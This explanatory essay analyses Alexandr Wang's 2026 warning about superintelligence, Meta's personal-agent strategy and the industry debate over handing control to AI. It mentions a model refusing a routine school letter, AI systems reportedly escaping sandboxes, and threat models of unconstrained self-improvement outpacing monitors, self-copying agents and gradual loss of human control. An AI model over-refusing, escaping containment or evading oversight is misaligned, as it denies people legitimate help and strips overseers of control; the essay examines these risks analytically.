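# Alexandr Wang's November 2026 superintelligence warning and Meta's commercial position

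## What Wang wrote and why his employer matters

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On Sunday 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He argued that AI will soon greatly surpass people in every field, that people may be unable to control it, and that the whole industry probably has to change course. Meta was promoting "personal superintelligence" to its users and investors at the time, and its models trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lichtenberg reported in the Fortune article *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI infrastructure. Why did an executive whose company was behind in AI, and spending heavily to catch up, warn that AI may escape human control?

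Superintelligence here means AI that is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word only for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A company might reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. A handover means letting AI systems take over decisions about society's future from humans, and "handoverism" is the belief that this should happen.

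### From Scale AI to Meta

Wang, 29, co-founded Scale AI in 2016. The company labels data, preparing the annotated examples that developers use to train their models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Wang moved to Meta as its first chief AI officer. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's AI models. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, noted that nobody in that post had previously said in public that humanity may not be able to stay in control.

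Before he worked for Meta, Wang wrote a long paper about the dangers of superintelligence, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, described its premise as being that superintelligence may be imminent and that the mere possibility would be highly destabilizing. Wang already had a commercial stake in AI when he wrote the paper, as the head of a company that sold data to developers, so it is evidence that his concern predates his job at Meta, but not that his concern is disinterested.

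### The proof behind the essay

The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prompted the essay. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one straight line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers fall among the other whole numbers. For 167 years nobody could prove the hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million prize for solving the problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, announced that he had found a proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

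The proof also covers a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. On 21 November, according to Sola (2026), in *« La superintelligence arrive »*, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib confirmed with several checking systems that the code proves the hypothesis. Wang's premise was therefore sound when he wrote, although Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, a Newsweek article of 23 November, still described the work as unchecked.

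The proof was also a rival's achievement. Wang's essay does not say who produced the proof, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* in the Free Press Journal. A reader could therefore finish the essay without learning that the model came from Anthropic. The day after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP problem about the limits of efficient computation. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), recounts both releases and mentions no Meta result.

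### From mathematics to self-improving AI

Wang starts his argument from the previous two years, in which models' practical abilities followed their gains in reasoning. In December 2024 models began to ace the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. He takes this as the moment when their raw reasoning exceeded what most coding, engineering and business tasks require. By November 2026, in his judgment, coding was nearly solved, and models had gained powerful skills in cybersecurity and in working as agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. He writes that what still keeps AI from greatly surpassing people everywhere is "no longer intelligence" but know-how specific to each field, experimentation, and what he calls plumbing, roughly the practical work of connecting a model to the data and tools that a job needs.

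Wang then uses the Riemann hypothesis to judge how hard other fields are. He ranks its proof above any other intellectual accomplishment in history and calls the atomic bomb "a homework problem" beside it. He reasons that if models can help with the hardest problem, fields with easier central problems are within their reach once the practical engineering is done. He counts AI research among these easier fields and expects most researchers to agree. He therefore concludes that models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", as The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) quotes him, and "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves. He also expects them to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

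Much depends on whether intellectual difficulty is a single scale with the Riemann hypothesis at the top, and Sola argues that it is not. A machine can check a formal proof, but a health policy has to work on real bodies, through real institutions, and among people with different values. Laboratories also depend on energy, chips, data and money, so an unlimited loop of self-improvement has yet to be demonstrated. Wang partly answers this by listing experimentation among the remaining obstacles, but he treats it as a minor one that will be overcome, which seems too hasty for medicine or diplomacy.

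The objection has less force for AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for decades, gave a narrower version of Wang's inference in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that the methods behind the proof should generalize to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. This seems right for much of the work, since a laboratory can try a new training method and see whether the resulting model scores higher. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected its proof in 2035. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as one more famous problem that happened to suit machines. Wang's warning depends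 most on the step from mathematics to AI research, which is better supported than his claim about nearly every field.

By his own account, Alpöge guided the model through the proof until "Claude began to leave me in awe". Sola warns against leaving Alpöge's choices out of the story. If a skilled mathematician had to choose the approach, the proof is evidence of what an expert can do with a model, but not that models can run a whole field of research unaided. Wang acknowledges some human involvement when he describes the proof as completed "with the help of" an alien mind that humans do not understand, but his conclusion that models will automate *all* of AI research leaves no role for an expert.

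### The doubt about control

Wang bases his doubt about human control on the speed of progress. He notes that mathematicians have not yet fully digested the proof, and says nearly every field could similarly advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and equally hard to imagine them controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

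Wang's comparison with the proof is a good one, and it extends further than he takes it. Mathematicians could establish within a day that 17 million lines of code were correct, without reading them, because they could check the code mechanically with Lean. Developers have no comparable test of whether an AI system designed by another AI system will do what people want, so they would have no such fallback if machines produced new systems faster than people could examine them.

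Wang's wording is more careful than the headlines it produced. Saying that something is "hard to imagine" is weaker than arguing that control is impossible. Both claims also concern extreme cases, namely self-improvement with no constraints at all and a mind a thousand times more capable than a person in every field. A reader could accept both and still believe that constrained self-improvement, or a more modest superintelligence, would be safe enough to build and sell. Wang does not say where the line between safe and unsafe falls, which is the question with practical consequences for a company that means to build superintelligence.

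### Lazy thinking and the handover

Wang then criticizes the AI industry itself for "a particular form of lazy thinking", the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. (The report in The News International wrongly presents this view as Wang's own.) He says much more is at stake, and "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He argues that the aim should be technology that leaves all humans with greater agency and empowerment.

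Some people in AI hold views like the one Wang was attacking. Eleven days earlier, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. This person expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped. Resigning oneself to a future that seems inevitable is very close to what Wang calls lazy. It is uncertain how common this view is. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo as putting support for a handover at 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community, and higher inside the AI companies, but this is one writer's estimate.

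Within the industry, the charge of handoverism is directed at Anthropic. Axios reported on 25 November that executives at rival companies were criticizing a belief they saw as widespread there: that people should let superintelligent systems make some of their decisions for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding this belief, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Wang accuses no company by name in his essay, but Anthropic's proof prompted it, and he condemns an attitude that competitors were attributing to Anthropic.

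### What the essay asks for

Wang wants progress in "the extremely urgent areas of safety, alignment and security", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. He thinks this is not enough and that companies must also start to think through "how we progress thoughtfully", because the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable "are likely solved". Sunil (2026) quotes this passage and the essay's central request in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, a report for The American Bazaar. Wang strongly believes that a good outcome is possible, but thinks it probably depends on "the whole industry" departing from the "default path".

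He does not say what those actions are. Faisal observes that the essay does not call for a halt, and Kanchwala notes that Wang does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the default path. The omission about Meta is more awkward because Wang directs the company's AI development. The phrase "the whole industry" also matters, because if only joint action will do, no single company, including Meta, is failing in its duty by carrying on until the others move.

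Others had made more specific proposals. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that developers use AI to monitor and control other AI. Trustworthy systems would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz, who describes the proposal, replies that it would need a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. He concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad in some other way. Wang's position is difficult even if that conclusion is too strong. He rejects a handover, doubts that people can control a superintelligence far beyond them, and works for a company that intends to build superintelligence. To reconcile these, he needs to explain which systems Meta would decline to build, and he does not do so in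 the essay.

### The follow-up post

The essay drew more than 8 million views in half a day and much anger, some of it from politicians. Wang wrote a second post in reply to Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama who had urged elected officials to stop the leading laboratories from handing control of humanity to machines. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," Wang wrote, adding that leadership mattered more than ever. He said that his warning was not unique and that he was proud of the safety efforts he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made.

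This time he did talk about Meta. According to Giella, he wrote that the company was investing more in safety every day and had put "rigorous processes" in place to make sure that each step was safe and positive. He also pointed to two pieces of conduct. Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse models for months, over safety concerns. And Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, Meta's among them, to spend "the vast majority of compute" on serving their users, not on recursive self-improvement. (Compute is the processing power on which AI systems train and run.)

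The post partly fills the gap in the essay by implying that Meta has already begun to leave the default path. The compute proposal is the closest either text comes to a concrete rule, but it is loose. Zuckerberg sets no percentage, and even a small share of Meta's computing power is a large amount. If "the vast majority" meant nine tenths, and computing power tracked capital spending, the remaining tenth in a year when Meta spent $140 billion would still come to $14 billion, about what Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. Such a rule would slow recursive self-improvement without ruling it out, whereas the doubt raised in the essay was whether people could control the process at all.

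The follow-up also leaves a tension in the original essay unresolved. Wang titled the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" and held that the problems of capability are likely solved, yet he called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. The most charitable reading is that he thinks superintelligence is technically within reach, but that people can still choose whether to build it without constraints and who makes the decisions afterwards. On that reading, the essay is a warning about how governments and companies, including Meta, will behave.

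People have responded to the warning in three main ways. Meta argues that the warning is consistent with its strategy, because an AI that serves each person's own aims is the alternative to handing society over to AI. Skeptics say the warning serves Meta's commercial interests, since a company that is behind in AI can gain from talk of imminent superintelligence and from distrust of the companies ahead of it. Others, including several members of Congress, say governments should act on the warning whatever Wang's motive was.

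## Meta's own case: AI that serves individuals instead of a handover to AI

Meta claims that the warning fits its strategy, based on an argument Zuckerberg has made since mid-2025. He has argued that every person should have their own superintelligence, and that a central system should not decide for everybody.

### The memo that Wang helped to write

Zuckerberg used the phrase "personal superintelligence" in an internal memo of 30 June 2025, obtained by Fortune (2025), that announced the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July he explained the idea publicly in a one-page memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Wang later said that he, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and other colleagues had helped write Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with the podcaster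 David Senra. Wang dated the thinking to June 2025, so he may have meant either memo.

In the public memo, Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that would help them achieve their goals, create things, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. He contrasted this with the view of others in the industry, whom he did not name, that superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity "will live on a dole of its output". He expected the rest of the decade to settle which way the technology went.

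That is a complaint about who directs AI and what it is for. The memo contains very little about losing control of AI. Zuckerberg opened by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which he welcomed as a sign that superintelligence was in sight. He did expect "novel safety concerns", and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced, or published for anyone to download, run and alter. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when he argued that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. The objection to central control was therefore there from the start, but the fear that Wang expressed sixteen months after the memo came later.

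### From a memo to a product

Lichtenberg reports that in January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect major progress that year in bringing personal superintelligence to users. By then the phrase referred to a product Meta planned to release. In February, after experimenting for weeks with a personal agent called OpenClaw, Wang and Friedman each wrote to Meta's board in favor of building a personal agent. Seven months later Meta released its own, the Muse assistant.

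The reasons Wang gave Senra for this choice were mostly commercial. Before the Scale deal, he had told Zuckerberg that Meta would be in an unusual position if superintelligence came, because AI would take over people's chores and leave them more time for friends and hobbies, which they already use Instagram and WhatsApp for. Meta's apps reach 3.5 billion people a day. Meanwhile, rivals were competing to build agents that write code. These reasons suggest that Meta would have built personal agents even if nobody there had worried about a handover, though they don't count against the safety argument, since a product can be both profitable and safer than the alternatives.

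The safety argument became prominent in the summer of 2026. In July Meta started an advertising campaign on the theme that "the future is for everyone", described in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026), and Zuckerberg published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). On 10 August he published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which is the fullest statement of the company's position. In October he and Wang appeared on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The show's summary in Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the two explained why superintelligence "belongs in the hands of billions", and it lists a segment on why AI will not be winner-take-all.

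### The argument from distribution

Neither man has set the argument out in steps, but Wang's essay and Zuckerberg's of August supply the parts between them:

1. People lose control if AI improves itself without limits, or if a single AI, or the few people who run it, makes society's decisions.
2. If everyone has a capable AI that pursues that person's own aims, the decisions stay with people, and they can check one another.
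3. Meta builds AI for individuals, while most other laboratories build it for companies, governments and other institutions.
4. Meta's product is therefore a safer path than the one the industry is on.

Zuckerberg defends the idea of mutual checks by arguing that no laboratory can build a single superintelligence that is benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to rank some people's values above others'. Democracies handle conflicting values by letting interests compete, and he wants the same for AI. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now, because today one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

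The argument is appealing as a reply to the resigned attitude that Wang attacked. The lab employee whom Teslo met could picture two futures, permanent rule by a benevolent AI or everyone dying, and he preferred the first. Meta offers an alternative to both. Teslo also wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that technology companies used to promise people more agency, and that AI is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce it. Meta can fairly say that it still promises people more agency.

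The wording of the texts also supports Meta's claim of consistency. Wang asked for technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and the 2025 memo had promised "a new era of personal empowerment where people will have greater agency". Zuckerberg had also described in the August essay how a self-improving system might become "the singular superintelligence we fear", so Wang was not breaking with his employer when he raised the same possibility in November.

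Wang did break with Meta's tone. Zuckerberg had complained that talk among AI developers was "filled with doom", and he compared AI with earlier inventions that people first feared and then prospered from. Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), noted that he made this comparison while AI systems were breaking out of the sandboxes meant to contain them. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang*, a summary of an earlier speech Wang gave as Meta's chief AI officer, calls his tone consistently optimistic, though he acknowledged potential concerns.

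### What Wang argued before he joined Meta

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper Wang wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt in March 2025, is good evidence that the gloom of his November 2026 warning was not new. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the paper describes three ways people could lose control of AI. Competition could erode control by pushing people to voluntarily hand over more and more decisions. Someone could release an agent that gathered resources and copied itself. Or a developer could start recursive self-improvement, which the paper calls "intelligence recursion" and which might run extremely fast.

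The paper also explains why anyone would start such a process. A state that feared losing a race might begin the recursion even if its leaders thought the risk of losing control was very high. Mowshowitz adds that companies have the same motive. The paper covers the central worry of Wang's 2026 essay in more detail than the essay does.

The paper's main proposal, however, was deterrence among states, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centers. Because everyone expected this, nobody would try to build superintelligence. The aim was to delay it until the world was ready. Mowshowitz doubted that this would work, since governments might not notice that a rival was close, believe it, or dare to act. In his essay, Wang appealed to the industry to change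 course, and in his follow-up post he appealed to leaders. His approach relies much more on the good will of companies such as his own than deterrence would.

Both texts favor several powers over one. The paper argued against a state monopoly on superintelligence because rivals would see it as a threat and escalate. Zuckerberg also wants no single system in charge. But superintelligence for billions of people is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposal to limit the most capable AI to a small number of actors. To keep that capability from terrorists, the paper proposed guarding AI chips and the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) much as governments guard the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons.

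Meta can partly reconcile them by offering everyone an assistant while keeping the weights secret and training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Mowshowitz was unconvinced by the paper's claim that such safeguards can strongly resist manipulation. Zuckerberg also said in August that Meta would soon resume publishing some models, and once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or enforce its refusals. He expects defenders to stay ahead because they will have more computing power than attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, and proposes that laboratories keep working to reduce the risk and adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples may be tolerable for software, where defenders can patch a flaw after an attack, but it looks reckless for an engineered disease. It is also hard to reconcile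 with the paper's aim of keeping the means to do harm out of the wrong hands.

### Self-improvement inside the laboratory

Giving the public AI assistants does not by itself limit what happens in the lab that trains them. A company could give everyone an excellent assistant while its unreleased models redesigned themselves in the same data centers.

Zuckerberg acknowledged this difficulty in the August essay. He wrote that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not let its AI direct "a substantial amount of compute capacity" to the task "will inherently fall behind". The danger, he explained, is that a system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough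 capacity to compete in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals. Wang cited this division of computing power in November as a sign of Meta's good faith.

Such a division is a kind of constraint, and Wang's doubt was about "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, so the two men do not contradict each other. But the remedy fails in Zuckerberg's own example. Suppose that the self-improving system receives 10 percent of the computing power and uses it 100 times as efficiently as the systems that serve people. It then has 1,000 units of intelligence for every 90 that serve people, or about 92 percent of the total. People would keep a majority only if the system's share of the computing power stayed below 1 percent, which is not a substantial amount.

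The remedy could still work if Meta quickly copied each gain in efficiency into the models that serve its users. Meta would have good reason to do this, since cheaper intelligence is worth a great deal to a company with billions of users. But the self-improving system would then have partly designed the assistants that are supposed to keep it in check. People would need a way to tell whether it had designed them faithfully, and developers lack that kind of test.

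Zuckerberg also writes in his essay that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". This seems wrong as a definition, because an AI can do research assigned by its developers. But if he believes it, he is proposing that Meta run a system with its own goals. He does not think this is inherently harmful as long as the overall balance of power favors people, and he asks laboratories to monitor the system's objectives and coordinate if they see harmful behavior. Wang's essay gives little reason to expect monitoring to be enough, since he foresees progress "beyond what humans can understand or monitor".

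Some of Meta's own researchers have suggested an approach that fits the warning better. They called building self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind" and proposed that people and AI do the research together, so that both get better at it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Meta's competitor Anthropic, thought this a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, as he wrote in *Import AI 437*. Joint research would limit self-improvement directly, because a human researcher would remain part of each round. It would also be slower whenever the human was the slowest part, and by Zuckerberg's reasoning a slower laboratory falls behind.

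### When everyone has an agent

Distributing AI widely protects better against a deliberate handover. One AI, or one company's AI, could take over society's decisions only if the rest of the world were too weak to resist, and billions of people with capable assistants would be better able to resist. How much better depends on how independent those assistants are. A billion copies of one model share its flaws, and if a flaw led them to favor the same bad outcome, they would not check one another. Zuckerberg partly accounts for this by wanting several leading laboratories whose models have different values. The protection then comes more from the number of laboratories than from the number of users.

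Unequal access weakens the checks too. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction additional computing power to the highest bidders. In the courtroom example, everyone would have a superintelligent lawyer, but a large company could pay for its lawyer to work a thousand times longer on the case. The free version might still leave a poor litigant far better off than today, which is a serious point in Meta's favor, but it might not improve the balance between the two sides.

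Meta's argument is weaker on the gradual loss of control, where Wang's earlier paper counts against it. As Mowshowitz describes the paper's account, control can erode without a central AI. Anyone who does not use AI as fully as possible becomes uncompetitive, so people choose, one after another, to hand over control. Personal agents could speed this up. In the lawyer example, litigants who overrule their superintelligent lawyers will usually do worse, so both sides learn to approve whatever their lawyers advise. The judge, facing arguments that no human can follow, needs an AI as well. Each person is still formally in charge of a personal agent, but people no longer decide the case in any useful sense. Mowshowitz similarly stresses that control has to be meaningful, and that people who hold it in name but cannot exercise it have lost it.

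An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has described this pressure. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that whatever an organization's original goal, it ends up bringing about the machine future sooner and "giving more of oneself to it".

Not all delegation is a handover. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, and he can ignore its suggestions without consequence. Mowshowitz points out that he gives some decision-making power to an AI every time he has it write code. Delegation becomes a handover when a person can't take the decision back without being badly worse off. That may happen with lawsuits, investments or running a business against competitors who delegate everything. The August essay predicts such businesses, with a few people and their agents running companies "at significant scale". Even so, losing control this way would probably be slower and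 easier to reverse than a transfer of power to one system, so Meta's path could be the safer of the two, though still risky.

### An agent that Meta runs

The argument also assumes that a personal agent serves its user's interests, and Zuckerberg addresses this assumption. He says most laboratories treat alignment as a way to enforce one central set of values, and he cites a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. For Meta, alignment means that an agent shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which not even Meta can see what a person tells the agent.

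Privacy does not give users control, though. In private mode Meta could not read a conversation, but it would still have trained the model, set the safety limits and decided when to replace one version with the next. Users can switch agents, which is a real check on Meta if rival agents are about as good. That check is weak if their current agent has years of their mail, health records and plans that no competitor can match. Publishing the weights would give users more control than any promise from Meta, but it would bring back the danger of misuse that Wang's 2025 paper was meant to prevent.

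Zuckerberg's main assurance is that people will not adopt agents they cannot trust. If billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, he concludes, then "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This does not follow, because adoption shows only that people like what they can see of a product. Billions of people use Instagram, and whether its feed serves their interests is still in dispute. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because people cannot easily judge advice from something far more capable than they are. Even perfect trust in today's assistants would be weak evidence that people could trust a superintelligence that Meta has yet to build.

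Wang's favorite use of the Muse assistant shows how small the gap between a user's goals and a company's could be. He told Cheeky Pint that his assistant buys him a different obscure tea every week, choosing from farms in places such as Taiwan and Japan. If some sellers paid Meta to be chosen, the tea would still arrive and Wang would have trouble noticing the difference. This case is hypothetical, but Meta's main business is selling influence over what people see and buy. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the August essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The essay's argument rests on agents serving their users, so it needed an explanation of how Meta would keep that service separate from advertising.

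## The view that the warning serves Meta's commercial interests

Skeptics can also point to two commercial interests besides advertising that could have influenced Meta. The company is competing with rivals whose models are better, and it needs shareholders to accept the cost of catching up.

The follower's-advantage argument is that a trailing company gains if everybody restrains recursive self-improvement, because the leader's advantage then stops compounding. Condemning a handover also hurts Anthropic, the leader. The investor argument is that spending well over $100 billion a year on AI infrastructure looks justified if superintelligence is about to arrive.

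Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to making the first argument on 25 November, three days after Wang's essay. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. But he was talking about unnamed chief executives, and Wang is not one. Two news reports only imply the investor argument, by putting facts side by side.

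### Why a company that is behind might want limits

When a laboratory's models help to build its next models, being ahead makes the laboratory faster, while rivals with weaker models get less help from them and fall further behind. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic told investors that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next" and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

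A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the leader has a 27-hour model and a follower is three months behind, a gap that is assumed here and not measured for Meta. Three months is 0.83 of a doubling period, so the leader's horizon is 2^0.83, or about 1.8, times the follower's, which is about 15 hours.

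If self-improvement halves the leader's doubling time to 1.8 months and leaves the follower's unchanged, the leader's horizon doubles 3.33 times in six months and reaches about 272 hours. The follower's doubles 1.67 times and reaches 48 hours, so the ratio grows from 1.8 to 5.7. If a limit holds both companies to the old pace, the leader reaches only 86 hours and the ratio stays at 1.8. The table adds two cases. The lag is the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to match the leader's horizon.

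| Situation after six months | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 272 hours | 48 hours | 5.7 | 9 months |
| A limit holds both to the old pace | 86 hours | 48 hours | 1.8 | 3 months |
| Both speed up | 272 hours | 153 hours | 1.8 | 1.5 months |
| Both slow to half the old pace | 48 hours | 27 hours | 1.8 | 6 months |

In this example, the follower has a 48-hour model with or without the limit, while the leader loses more than two thirds of the horizon it would otherwise have had. This partly answers the objection that a warning invites laws that would also bind Meta, because a law that applies equally to every laboratory can still restrict the leader far more.

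But Wang cannot control what legislation follows his warning. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly, whose post Lichtenberg quotes, asked how many more warnings it would take to get "the all-hands-on-deck reaction this deserves". Neither she nor Favreau was asking for a narrow rule about self-improvement. Angry legislators could just as easily restrict new data centers, the publication of model weights, or personal agents, and any of these restrictions could hurt Meta at least as much as Anthropic.

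The example also assumes that only the leader speeds up. If Meta's models could improve themselves equally well, the ratio would stay at 1.8 and the lag would shrink to six weeks, so Meta would do better without a limit. Zuckerberg probably had this in mind in August, when he warned that laboratories that neglect self-improvement will fall behind.

Some observers have drawn the opposite conclusion from Meta's position in the race. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, described Zuckerberg as trying to keep Meta from "being stymied in catching up to competitors". On this reading, a company that is behind wants no restraint at all. The strongest evidence for this is that Zuckerberg distanced himself in September from calls for pacing the frontier, in which the companies building the most capable AI would coordinate to slow it down (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances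 Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, went further, arguing that Meta's October models had ended any hope of pacing because coordination fails if one party refuses to take part.

Both readings can be right if they concern different kinds of restraint. If everyone slows to half the old pace, the ratio stays at 1.8 but the follower's lag grows from three months to six. A company that hopes to catch up would dislike that, but it could still welcome a rule that only stopped the leader's models from speeding up the leader's research. Zuckerberg took roughly these positions in 2026, when he rejected a coordinated slowdown but wanted laboratories to devote most of their computing power to users.

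That fit is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on it as evidence of motive.

Zuckerberg's belief in AI for individuals would lead him to the same position. And if self-interest can explain both supporting and opposing restraint, it could have explained almost anything Meta did.

### The dispute over handover

Limits on self-improvement would hurt any leading AI company, but Wang's attack on a "handover" could have hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, because people already associated the idea with that company when he wrote.

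The debate began among people who worry about AI safety. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", which separated two positions that critics tend to treat as one. Parekh (2026) summarizes the distinction in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. In the most extreme of the possible arrangements he described, people ask a godlike AI to organize the world as it sees fit.

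Teslo brought the debate to a wider public with an essay on 11 November. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She asked what democracy would mean under such rule and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubted that anyone could show an AI was benevolent enough to rule. Her essay criticized a way of thinking found across the field rather than any one company.

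Five days later the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term "handoverism" to a much larger audience. He wrote on X that it was "critically important" for people thinking about AI to know the term, because many in the field believed humanity should, or inevitably would, hand control of the world to AI. His post had about 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it. According to Parekh, both Gurley and Teslo quoted Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which listed its shares that week.

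OpenAI's leaders were making similar criticisms. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, called the acceptance of handover "the silent consensus". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the DealBook Summit in November that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Wang was therefore joining an existing criticism when he wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a handover.

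In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios report of 25 November, Mills (2026) connected these remarks to Anthropic. Her sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they say, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational, or even unethical.

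Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei had said that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give humans orders. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills listed Wang's sentence about handover among the rebukes from rival executives but noted that the critics had not yet named Anthropic.

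Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governance from automation, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which might also make decisions more efficiently, and said efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". The Straits Times pointed out that he did not say where the line should be or address his earlier remarks.

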